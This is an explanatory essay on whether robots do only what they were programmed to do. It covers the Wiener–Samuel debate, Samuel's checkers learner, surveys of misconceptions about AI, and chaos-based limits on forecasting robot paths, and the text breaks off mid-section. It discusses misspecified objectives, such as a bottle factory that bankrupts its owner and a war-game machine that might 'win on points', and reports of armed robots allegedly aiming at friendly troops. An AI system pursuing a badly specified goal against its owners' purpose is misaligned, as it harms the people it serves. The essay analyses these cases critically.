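# Do Robots Do Only What They Were Programmed to Do? Programming, Prediction, Understanding and Control

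## The belief that robots do only what they were programmed to do

A robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically. Factory arms, robot vacuum cleaners, drones and driverless cars are robots. A toy car on a remote-control cable is not, because the person holding the control makes every decision. Every robot runs a program, the instructions its computer executes. Many people find this reassuring because they believe a robot does only what it was programmed to do, so its makers know what it will do and can control it.

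In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) called the belief behind this conclusion a common misconception. They suspected that it was part of the reason the ethics of robots had attracted so little attention in the United States. They thought the belief was badly out of date and gave five reasons.

Lin and colleagues trace the belief to a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Programs now run to millions of lines, and nobody on the teams that write them knows the whole. Parts of a large program may also interact in ways that no one expected or tested, so no individual can say with absolute certainty what a given command will do. Short programs can cause problems too, because simple rules can create dilemmas. Their example is Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid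 a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself. Asimov's plots depend on cases where these rules conflict. Complex programs can also produce emergent behaviour that nobody wrote into them. Finally, some robots learn from experience, and Lin and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict what such a robot will learn. They argue that designers who could predict this would program the robot that way and skip the learning.

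The five arguments vary in strength. No single engineer knows the whole of an airliner, yet airliners are fairly predictable, so divided knowledge does little to make a machine unpredictable unless it combines with untested interactions. "Absolute certainty" is also a very high standard, since nobody has it even about simple machines like toasters. For emergence, the report relies on two books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and gives no worked example. The argument about learning is the cleverest, but it proves less than it seems to. Someone who trains a robot arm to pick up cups may be quite confident that it will learn to do so, yet be unable to write down the motor commands. Training can be worth the trouble because the details are hard to write, even when the broad result is easy to foresee.

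### The inference in four steps

None of the five reasons denies that a robot executes its program. Lin and colleagues object to what people conclude from it. Laid out in full, the popular reasoning runs like this:

1. The robot only executes its program.
2. People made the program.
3. So people can predict what the robot will do.
4. So people can control it.

Practically every robot does only what it was programmed to do, leaving aside broken hardware, but this claim is nearly empty. A robot that drives into a wall because of a programming mistake is executing its program just as faithfully as one that stops in front of the wall. Whatever a robot does, someone can say afterwards that its program made it do that, so the claim doesn't help us predict what the robot will do.

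The claim sounds informative because "what it was programmed to do" has two meanings. It can mean whatever follows from the instructions in the machine, and robots always do what they were programmed to do in this sense. It can also mean what the programmers wanted, which engineers call the specification, a statement of what the robot is supposed to do in the form of rules, requirements or a numerical reward. Robots often don't do what they were programmed to do in this second sense. The belief seems certain because of the first meaning and reassuring because of the second.

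It is also true that people made the program, but they may have written its rules by hand or set up a training process that determined millions of numbers no one chose.

The step from "people made it" to "people can predict it" needs a further premise, that whoever makes a set of instructions can foresee what will happen when they are followed. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel were already arguing over that premise in 1960. The argument also leaves out the robot's surroundings, which its programmers did not make. The program acts on readings from those surroundings, so what the robot does depends partly on them.

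Control is a separate problem from prediction. Meteorologists can forecast a hurricane days ahead but cannot divert it. A dog's owner may have no idea where the dog will run next, but a two-metre lead limits how far it can go. So even if people could predict robots completely, they might not be able to control them, and being unable to predict robots would not by itself mean that people had lost control.

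### One robot, taken apart

The design of the robot vacuum cleaner is an old one. Lin and colleagues trace mobile robots back to Elmer and Elsie, two wheeled "tortoises" that the physiologist W. Grey Walter built in 1950. Photocells detected light, bumpers detected obstacles, and a few built-in behaviours let the machines wander, steer round things and recharge their batteries. They responded to each stimulus without planning.

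A basic robot vacuum might have two sensors, a switch behind the bumper and a downward-facing detector that registers the edge of a staircase. More expensive models add a camera or a laser scanner. The robot's program is all the software on board, including the parts that check the battery. Its controller is the part of that software that turns sensor readings into movements. In a simple model, the controller could be little more than a rule to back up, turn, and drive on when the bumper switch closes.

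A manufacturer could instead let a simulated cleaner try out movements in thousands of simulated rooms and strengthen those that left the floor clean. The result would be a learned policy, a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or trial and error instead of from hand-written rules. Either way, the robot's path across a room also depends on things outside the robot, such as carpet, chair legs, a charging cable and perhaps a cat, and any account of that path has to mention them.

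Three words need fixing before they can do any work.

Whether a robot is predictable depends on who is predicting, what information and time they have, how far ahead they are predicting, and how accurate they need to be. The owner of a robot vacuum can predict that most of the living room will be clean in an hour, but not where the machine will be ten minutes after it starts. An engineer with a floor plan and a simulator might be able to predict its position, at least to within a metre.

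People understand a robot when they can say why it acted as it did and what it would have done in a different situation. For example, someone who can say that a robot turned because its bumper touched a chair leg, and that without the chair it would have gone straight on to the wall, understands a small part of its behavior.

People control a robot when they can keep its behaviour within chosen limits, including by stopping it in time. For example, closing the living-room door limits where a robot vacuum can go.

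In daily use, a person may be able to control, predict or understand a robot cleaner without being able to do all three. An owner who has shut the door controls where the cleaner can go without knowing what route it will take. Another owner may know from long experience that it will get stuck under the sofa, but have no idea why. A technician reading the log may be able to explain fully why it fell down the stairs, including the smear of dust on its detector, but too late to prevent the fall.

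### How common the belief is

Lin and colleagues cited no survey when they called the belief common. Survey data has appeared since, mostly about chatbots. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed a nationally representative weighted sample of 2,301 American adults. Mishra (2026) analyzed the data they released in *How do people think AI works?* Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

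Another question asked how such systems learn to write. Programmers wrote down the rules, according to 33% of respondents, while 39% correctly answered that the systems process huge amounts of text. Older people were more likely to say that programmers wrote the rules, and the youngest adults most often answered correctly.

The headline figure of 45% measures a different mistake. People who imagine a database are thinking of storage, though like those who believe in a script, they assume that somebody settled the answer beforehand. The 21% and the 33% measure the belief discussed here more cleanly. The four shares for the first question add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had no way to say "don't know". Blind guessing among four options would produce 25% correct answers, uncomfortably close to the 28% observed.

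Classroom research has found the same belief in small samples. Marx, Witt and Leonhardt (2024), in *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning*, interviewed five students about facial recognition and ChatGPT and identified six misconceptions, one of which they called "Programmed Behavior". Five interviews can show that a misconception exists, but not how common it is. A later paper, Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner's *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, defines it as the belief that human developers determine in advance, entirely or in part, what a machine-learning model does, and lists several other studies that report it. Some pupils in those studies assumed that AI needs no training. One explanation is that students who cannot explain a learning system assume it works like the ordinary programs they already know.

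In that later paper's experiment, 83 German ninth-graders attended a three-hour workshop in which they photographed 3D-printed figurines, trained an image classifier on the pictures, tested it and improved it. Their scores on a test of machine-learning concepts rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51. But after the workshop, significantly fewer of them recognised as true the statement that a text-generating model uses rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suspect that because the workshop emphasised how much developers shape the process, pupils may have concluded that developers decide everything. The study had no comparison group, so this remains a guess. It is plausible, though, because pupils who learn that people are responsible for a system can easily infer that those people foresaw what it would do.

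Teaching material sometimes encourages this belief. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Misconceptions* page says that AI, even when it seems to act independently, "is still following rules set by humans". The page aims to correct the idea that AI has a mind, and one of its examples is a driverless car changing lanes. But it also explains that AI detects patterns in large amounts of data, which is hard to reconcile with humans having set the rules. *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies and lists among learners' conceptions the view that AI is complex and unpredictable in its results. It comments that humans design and program these systems and can make them transparent, but adds that data and conditions of use influence the results. The review doesn't claim that every conception it lists is wrong, but a teacher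 skimming its table could conclude that a student who finds AI unpredictable needs correcting.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Finnish primary school students' conceptions of machine learning*, Mertala, Fagerlund and colleagues (2024) asked 197 pupils what machine learning is. Only 7.6% described it as coding, while 34% said it was about teaching machines, the most accurate of the answers, though the phrase "machine learning" already contains part of that answer. In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about artificial intelligence*, however, Mertala and Fagerlund (2024) found that some of the 195 children studied pictured AI as a machine with its intelligence pre-installed. Most of the children rated their own knowledge as low, and the researchers considered such ideas shallow.

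Almost all of this concerns chatbots or AI in general and may not carry over to robots. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, chatbots were the most common answer, and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Children may differ. In *'What Do Children Think About AI?'*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026) surveyed 233 primary pupils, and those who tried to define or draw AI often came up with robots or digital devices. No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample whether robots do only what they were programmed to do. My best guess is that the belief is more common about robots than about chatbots, since people have watched machines repeat the same actions for a century.

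The closest evidence about robots themselves comes from American courts. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) searched summaries of court decisions for the word "robot" and examined cases where judges applied it to people. Across tort, criminal and immigration law, judges had a surprisingly uniform idea of a robot as something that looks and acts like a person but has no discretion and cannot depart from its instructions. Alabama's supreme court wrote in 1973 that a trial judge is a human being, not a robot. Other judges distrusted "robotic" witnesses, or treated people who committed crimes under another's robotic control as less responsible. That last use shows why the belief matters, because if a robot cannot deviate from its instructions, the blame falls on whoever gave them.

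Calo allows that a judge's figure of speech may not express a considered view of engineering. But Calo found the same mental model in a parallel study of more than fifty years of cases involving robots or close analogues. The study's abstract, which the University of Miami School of Law published as *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'* (2016), describes judges who assume that a robot can act "only as exactly directed".

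### The opposite error

Other people make the opposite mistake and credit robots with a will of their own. Calo cites the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart, who use the term "Android Fallacy" for treating robots differently merely because they resemble people. Young children seem prone to a similar mistake. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, children aged five to seven credited a robot and a human child with a similar ability to choose. The impression depends on the machine and on age. Neuroscience News reports that in a study of the voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Nao, children saw some agent-like features in each, and older children saw fewer. The lead author, Teresa Flanagan, told Cosmos in *Be careful around the home* that children don't seem to think a Roomba does much thinking or feeling.

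Adults may be harder to persuade. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, described a man sitting in a driverless car without touching the wheel and asked whether the car had acted freely. Respondents attributed less free will to the car than to a human driver. This is very weak evidence, because the respondents were only 25 self-selected volunteers. Someone can also deny that a car acts freely without believing that its makers can predict what it will do.

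The two errors share the premise that a machine either follows its program, and is therefore predictable, or surprises people, and therefore has a mind of its own. Lin and colleagues recount a case that shows the problem. In April 2008, news reports said that the military had grounded several SWORDS units, mobile robots armed with machine guns, in Iraq. Early accounts claimed that the robots had aimed at friendly soldiers without being commanded to. Later accounts denied this and acknowledged only malfunctions during development and testing. If the early accounts had been right, a person who thinks robots do only what they were programmed to do would look for whoever gave the order, and a person who thinks robots have wills would conclude that they had mutinied. But a program could have aimed the guns at the soldiers while following its instructions exactly, in a situation its writers had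 never tested.

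## Following instructions and foreseeing the results

The best-known statement that machines only follow orders is a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In the last of her accompanying *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

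Lovelace's sentence is about giving the engine orders. Somebody has to know how to state the procedure, but that person may have no idea what it will produce. People often quote her as though she had claimed that users would know the results in advance. Yet in the next lines she predicted that running formulas through the engine would throw the subjects they described "into new lights", which could hardly happen if mathematicians already saw everything their formulas implied.

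Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines might think. He restated it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, which he could answer directly. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. This argument is weak, since people who predict hastily are surprised by many things, and Turing did not expect it to silence his critics. His much better reply was that the objection rests on a fallacy, the assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but can foresee practically none of the games that people will play by them.

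The results of even a very short program can be hard to foresee. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, lists a few lines that find a square root. The program starts with a guess of 1, divides the number by the guess, averages the result with the guess, and repeats until the square of the guess is within 0.001 of the number. Each line is clear, but as Minsky points out, it takes a mathematical analysis to show that the repetition ends in an acceptable answer. The last line in the online text of the essay, perhaps because of a typist's mistake, tells the machine to print V, the leftover error, when Minsky surely meant R, the root. Given the number 9, a computer following these instructions would work out a root of 3.00009 and then print −0.00055.

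### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attributed to the man in the street the attitude that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He wrote that people took this to mean a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could interfere with it or change its policy at any time. Wiener rejected this attitude entirely.

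Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to comprehend the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later. He worried that this understanding could come too late, because machines work faster than people. A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it performed it, and criticism after that does no good. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but brakes too late to avoid hitting it.

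Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insisted that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought anyone who denied this had to either believe in magic or consider the human will an illusion.

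Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers, and Samuel had written it.

### How the checkers program worked

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes the program in enough detail to show why each man thought it supported his view. The program ran on an IBM 704, a large computer of the time, and took about 30 seconds per move.

To choose a move, the program first worked out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. Then it gave each position at the end of these sequences a score, which was a weighted sum:

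score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 16 × feature 16)

A feature was a number the program could calculate from the board, such as how many men a side had on eight central squares, or how many squares a side could move to. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. A separate term for being ahead in pieces always counted, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine, and picked the move that came out best.

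Changing the weights can change the machine's move. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener used three features, command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and imagined weighting them 10, 3 and 2 or 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move would put the machine two points ahead in command and one behind in mobility, and another would put it one ahead in command and two ahead in mobility, with the pieces level in both cases. The first set of weights scores these moves 17 and 16. The second set scores them 14 and 17, so the machine plays the second move instead of the first.

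Samuel did not know the right weights, so he wrote a procedure for finding them. The program played itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game, while Alpha's kept changing. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the board on its previous move with the score it now reached by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight; if it was lower, they needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with these corrections and set the weights from the records. In the first tests, when a feature had had the poorest record eight times, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

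When Alpha won a game, Beta copied its weights. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck.

Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven of its 28 test games. Fairly good amateurs who played it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. The weights changed wildly during these games. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them dropped from the top and came back with their signs reversed, so that what had counted for a position now counted against it. Samuel then made the procedure more stable and ran it again. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the largest learned weight was four times the next largest and belonged to a feature that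 combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. Samuel had put that feature on the list, but he had not decided that it should matter most.

Arthur Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program.

Wiener took this as proof that such machines escape their makers' fully effective control. In *God and Golem* he added an argument about foresight. He admitted that, in one sense, the designer had built all the machine's unexpected skill into it. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. This is a good argument, because a player who knows every reply in advance can plan a game around them and beat any opponent that isn't flawless. Samuel's program did have flaws. After 28 games, for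 example, it still could not win with two kings against one sheltering in a double corner.

The defeats prove that Samuel could not foresee the program's moves during a game, though with enough time he could have worked out any of them. Scoring a position with 16 features took the computer 7.5 milliseconds, so it could score at most 4,000 positions in 30 seconds. A person who needed a minute for each would take nearly 67 hours to work out the machine's next move. Samuel was right that the move follows from the rules and the current weights, but Wiener was also right that a person would work it out too late to use it.

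Samuel's losses to his checkers program are weaker evidence that he had lost control of it. Wiener himself reports that Samuel, who had never been a checkers expert, won again after some instruction and practice. Even while he was losing, Samuel could stop the program, restore its earlier weights or change its features by hand.

### The order that ruins its owner

Wiener's second worry had little to do with clever play. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by making an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory would have worked as ordered, but the order left out that he only wanted bottles he could sell.

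Wiener compared this to old stories in which magic grants exactly what was asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country really wants, he warned, the machine might win on points in a way that destroys the country. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats Wiener's essay as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines, in a decade when many people feared that human-made weapons would annihilate them.

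Wiener had this idea before 1960. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he warned in a 1949 essay, which the *New York Times* commissioned but did not print, that machines would do what people ask, even when people should have asked for something else. On this view, perfect obedience is not reassuring, and a less obedient factory might have done its owner less harm.

Samuel addressed a small version of the same problem in a footnote. His procedure adjusted the weights so that the score of the present position would match the score of the position a few moves later. A program could meet that requirement perfectly by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes, but it would learn nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to keep the term for being ahead in pieces. Engineers who train robots with badly designed rewards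 face the same problem today.

### Four readings of one sentence

The sentence "it does exactly what it was programmed to do" can be about the machine's instructions or its author's wishes, but Wiener and Samuel were also arguing about what the author foresaw and chose. That makes four readings:

- It executes its code.
- It does what its author intended.
- It does what its author could foresee.
- It does nothing that its author did not choose.

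The checkers program and the bottle factory both execute their code, including any mistakes in it. For part of Samuel's second series of tests, a programming error disabled the routine that passed Alpha's weights to Beta. Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this case, because the hardware did not malfunction. The program was following the instructions Samuel had given it, but he did not know at the time that they contained the error.

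Whether a machine does what its author intended depends on how one describes the intention. Samuel wanted a program that got better at checkers, and he got one. He did not want its weights to swing wildly, or weak opponents to mislead it frequently by playing badly. The factory owner intended to make as many bottles as possible, but only because he intended to make money. When Samuel wrote that a machine's intentions are the programmer's "as specified in advance", he overlooked the difference between what a programmer specifies and the purpose behind it. The machine receives only the specification, so if that captures the purpose badly, the machine has no other source from which to correct it.

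Minsky observed that programmers often have no particular result in mind, only a range of acceptable results, and write procedures that choose among them. This is a sensible way to program, and it means that a programmer can get a result they wanted without knowing beforehand which one it would be.

The two examples differ in how easily the results could be foreseen. Samuel could foresee the broad outline of his checkers program's behaviour, for instance that it would make only legal moves and would try to stay ahead in pieces. He could not foresee the weights it would settle on or its next move in a game. The bottle factory's result takes only simple arithmetic to predict. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, the owner has 7.2 million bottles in the warehouse after 180 days. He could have worked this out beforehand but didn't. If demand collapsed after he gave the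 order, he may have had no way of knowing, but then he lacked information about his customers, and knowing more about the machine would not have helped him. Wiener presents both cases as dangers of automation, and they are, but only the checkers program shows that a machine's behaviour can be hard to work out.

The claim that a machine does only what its author chose is false in both cases if "choose" has its ordinary meaning. Nobody chose the final weights, and no owner chooses bankruptcy. Samuel's idea of "subsidiary intentions" can be used to defend the claim, since the weights followed from rules he did choose. But if choosing a rule means choosing everything that follows from it, the claim means only that the machine executes its code. It still has some use in assigning blame, because an owner who sets no upper limit on production is responsible for that omission.

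Of the four readings, only the one about foresight supports the inference that whoever programs a machine can predict what it will do. The machine's behavior follows from its instructions and inputs, but, as Turing pointed out, somebody still has to work out what follows, and Samuel's 67 hours show how long that can take. Choosing the procedure doesn't guarantee foresight either, since a family can agree to roll a die for where to eat without knowing where it will go.

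Knowing what a program's author intended helps to predict some of its behaviour. Someone who knows that a checkers program is designed to win, and that it plays very well, can predict that it will beat a novice without being able to predict a single move. Similarly, Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Confidence in such predictions comes from the program's record, not from the author's intention alone, since several of Samuel's early attempts to program a machine to learn failed.

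All this assumes that a program has a single author, but Lin and colleagues noted that large programs do not. Minsky described how a programmer who keeps adding half-understood patches to a large program loses track of the details and "begins to hope instead of know".

### Surprise without a will

Samuel was right that a surprising result is no evidence that a machine has a will. If someone multiplies two seven-digit numbers on a pocket calculator, the answer will almost certainly be new to them, but nobody takes that as a sign that the calculator has a will. The same holds for a program that surprises its author by winning. Where a program's purpose came from is a separate question, and in the checkers program it came from Samuel. He fixed the sign of the term for being ahead in pieces, so that losing pieces counted as bad. He noted that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have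 played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose, and learning would only have made it better at that. The program could adjust other things, but it could not change that sign.

Samuel's reply doesn't answer Wiener, because Wiener's case does not depend on machines having wills, and the bottle factory in his example has none. Samuel had some reason to think Wiener was attributing wills to machines, since Wiener wrote that they show originality and compared them to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But there is a third possibility besides magic and the illusion of free will, which is that a set of instructions can have consequences far beyond what the person who wrote them foresaw.

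Wiener and Samuel were closer than their quarrel suggests. Wiener wrote in a 1952 paper that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. Samuel (1981), in comments on that paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani, judged this conclusion still valid, though he called Wiener's later fear of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused those who shared it of "flaying the computer for man's failings". The bottle factory fits Wiener's 1952 description, since the failing is the owner's and the machine multiplies it.

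Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from also suits his own kind of program especially well. In the 1959 paper he distinguished two ways of making a machine learn. One was to start with a randomly connected network, modelled loosely on nerves, and shape it with rewards and punishments. The other, which he thought far more efficient, was to build a highly organised system that could learn only certain specific things. He took the second route, so he could list every feature his program was able to weigh, which would not have been possible with a random network.

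## Why a fixed program can produce movements nobody can forecast

Samuel's checkers program began each move with an exact record of the board. A piece is on one square or another, and sitting 3 millimetres off-centre doesn't affect the game. Robots have no such exact starting point. This is a second reason, besides the amount of calculation, why people fail to foresee what a program will do.

Most controllers are deterministic, which means that they produce the same result every time from exactly the same starting state and inputs. (Some learned policies choose their actions partly at random.) On a real floor, the starting state and inputs are never exactly the same twice. Suppose someone sets a robot vacuum on the same chalk mark twice, but points it one degree further to the left the second time. After five metres the two paths are about 9 cm apart, which is enough for the vacuum to hit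 a chair leg on one run and miss it on the other, and after that the two runs have little in common.

Sensor noise has a similar effect. If the rule is to turn when a wall is less than 50 cm away, the sensor may register 49 cm on one run and 51 cm on the next, at the same spot. Where the robot reacts also depends on when it takes a reading, since a robot that moves at 30 cm per second and reads its sensors 20 times a second travels 1.5 cm between readings. The program works correctly in all of these cases, but it receives different inputs.

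In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, Nehmzow and Walker (2003) attribute a mobile robot's behaviour to three things: its body, including sensors and motors; its surroundings; and its task, which usually means its control program. They compare the whole arrangement to an analog computer, which computes by a physical process, much as a lens does with light. Reading the whole program therefore reveals only one of this computer's inputs.

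### How fast small differences grow

Imagine two runs of the same robot that begin in almost the same state, with a small gap d(0) between them. A robot's state includes its heading and speed as well as its position. In many systems the gap grows, on average, by the same factor every second as long as it stays small:

d(t) = d(0) · e^(λt)

Here d(t) is the gap after t seconds, e is about 2.718, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate. If λ is 0.3 per second, the gap grows by about 35% each second and doubles every 2.3 seconds. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks, as when two robot vacuums start in different corners and home in on the same charging dock. If λ is zero, the gap may still grow, but not exponentially. Physicists call a system chaotic when λ is positive and the motion stays within a bounded region.

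The formula also shows how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose a forecast is good enough while its error stays below some tolerance. The forecast fails at the time T when the gap reaches the tolerance:

tolerance = d(0) · e^(λT)

Dividing both sides by d(0) and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = ln(tolerance / d(0)) / λ

Because errors grow exponentially, measuring the start ten times more precisely lengthens the forecast by only a fixed number of seconds, ln(10)/λ, however good the measurement already was. If errors grew in proportion to time, the same improvement would let forecasters predict ten times further ahead. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* describes the horizon's dependence on the initial error and the tolerance as "logarithmically weak", so λ largely determines the horizon.

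Some writers leave out the tolerance and use 1/λ, the Lyapunov time. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. This is a rule of thumb, since 1/λ equals the horizon T only if the forecaster's tolerance is e times the initial error. Someone who measures the starting state well can forecast several times further ahead.

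### A robot under a camera

Nehmzow and Walker estimated λ for a real wheeled research robot, the Pioneer II. A camera above the arena logged the robot's x and y position every 250 milliseconds.

They first ran two programs in the same square arena, which had smooth, light-coloured walls. One made the robot follow the walls, and they logged 13,041 positions over 54 minutes. The other made it act like an "active billiard ball" that crossed the arena and avoided obstacles, and they logged 26,196 positions over 109 minutes. They then kept the billiard-ball program and changed the arena, recording 125 minutes with an obstruction in the centre and 136 minutes with one off-centre.

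No one can start a real robot twice in almost identical states, so the researchers had to find pairs of nearby states within each recording. They used a method by the physicist Alan Wolf and colleagues, which finds two moments when the system was in nearly the same state, measures how quickly its later states diverged, and averages this rate over the whole record. A robot's position alone does not show which way it is heading, so such methods use several successive positions to represent the full state.

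For wall following, λ was about 0.1 per second. For the billiard ball, it was about 0.3 per second in all three arenas.

Suppose an observer knows the robot's starting position to within 1 cm and wants to forecast its position to within 1 m. The gap may grow a hundredfold, and ln(100) is 4.6, so the horizon is 46 seconds for wall following and about 15 seconds for the billiard ball. Better measurements help like this:

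| Initial error | Wall following (λ = 0.1) | Billiard ball (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 46 s | 15 s |
| 1 mm | 69 s | 23 s |
| 0.1 mm | 92 s | 31 s |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision lets an observer forecast the billiard ball's position about 8 seconds further ahead. To forecast it one minute ahead, the observer would need to know its starting position to within 15 billionths of a metre, and for two minutes, to within less than the width of a proton. If the formula holds that far, no instrument will ever be good enough for the two-minute forecast, even if the observer has the complete program and a perfect simulator. But an observer who measures the robot's position every second can forecast the next few seconds very well, all day.

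### How far to trust the numbers

These horizons are rough. Nehmzow and Walker give λ to one digit with no margin of error, so a value of 0.3 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, and the 15 seconds could be anything from 13 to 18. They also made only one recording for each combination of program and arena.

Noise is a more serious problem. Nehmzow and Walker expected that wall following under ideal conditions, such as in a simulation, would have an exponent very close to zero, because following the wall keeps bringing the robot back to the same path. So some of the measured 0.1, perhaps most of it, may come from slipping wheels, imperfect sensors or the camera. Noise adds new errors at every moment, but the formula describes only the growth of an initial error. *Deterministic chaos in mobile robots* (2015) checked for this problem with several tests on recordings of robots' positions. One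 of them compares the recording with altered copies that lack its nonlinear structure. If the copies look just as chaotic as the original, the apparent chaos is weak evidence of real chaos. Nehmzow and Walker report no test of this kind.

The billiard-ball result is also puzzling. An ideal ball bouncing around an empty square table is not chaotic. Two balls that start close together move apart only in proportion to time, so λ is zero. The mathematician Yakov Sinai showed in 1970 that adding a round post makes the gap grow exponentially. If the robot had moved like an ideal ball, λ should have jumped when Nehmzow and Walker added the obstruction, but it stayed at about 0.3. The unpredictability must therefore have come from something else, such as the way the robot turned at the walls, noise, or the program itself. Nehmzow and Walker describe the robot as "moving randomly" through the arena.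 This may be a loose description of bouncing about, but if the program drew random numbers, they account for part of the 0.3, and the robot's movement was not deterministic.

The formula applies λ to an initial gap of 1 cm, although mathematicians define λ for an infinitely small initial gap over an infinitely long time. *Predictability*, a physics review, derives the same horizon but calls it "too naive" for any realistic system. λ is also an average over the whole motion, so a robot may be easy to forecast while it crosses open floor and very hard to forecast as it grazes an obstacle. Finally, the gap cannot grow beyond the distance between the arena's opposite corners.

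The Lyapunov exponent is also less useful for a system with both fast and slow parts, because it mostly reflects the fastest part. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* concludes that the exponent "may play no role at all" when the initial error is not very small. For example, a delivery robot with a wobbly antenna might have a large λ because the antenna's position is impossible to forecast two seconds ahead, even though the robot's route down the corridor is easy to foresee. *Predictability in the large* introduced one remedy, which is to measure a separate growth rate for each size of error. An engineer who cares about errors of metres can then ignore how millimetre errors grow.

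Still, the comparison between the two tasks is more trustworthy than either number, because Nehmzow and Walker used the same robot, camera, arena and method for both, and the difference is threefold and in the expected direction.

### Whether the program decides how predictable a robot is

Nehmzow and Walker found that λ changed a lot when they changed the program but not noticeably when they changed the arena. They inferred that a robot's behaviour depends far more on its program, which people choose, than on its surroundings, which people often cannot choose. This made them more hopeful of a theory that would let engineers design control programs without trial and error and predict what a robot will do before the experiment. They said that the results needed consolidation, and proposed running both programs in an arena of a different shape, where they expected to find λ values of 0.1 and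 0.3 again.

Their three arenas were too similar to support much of this, since all were the same square, with or without an obstruction. A sloping floor, a patch of carpet or people walking through would have been a harder test. The wall follower's regular movement also depends on the wall, since without one the same program would have nothing to follow.

A simulation in *Closed-loop robots driven by short-term synaptic plasticity* (Martin, Sándor and Gros, 2016) supports the opposite emphasis. The robot is a ball half a metre across that rolls when three weights slide along rods inside it. Each weight is controlled by one artificial neuron, a simple unit that adds up its inputs. The neuron receives a signal from a sensor that measures its weight's position, and the other two neurons send signals that inhibit it. Martin and colleagues set the noise in the simulation to zero, so the system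 was deterministic.

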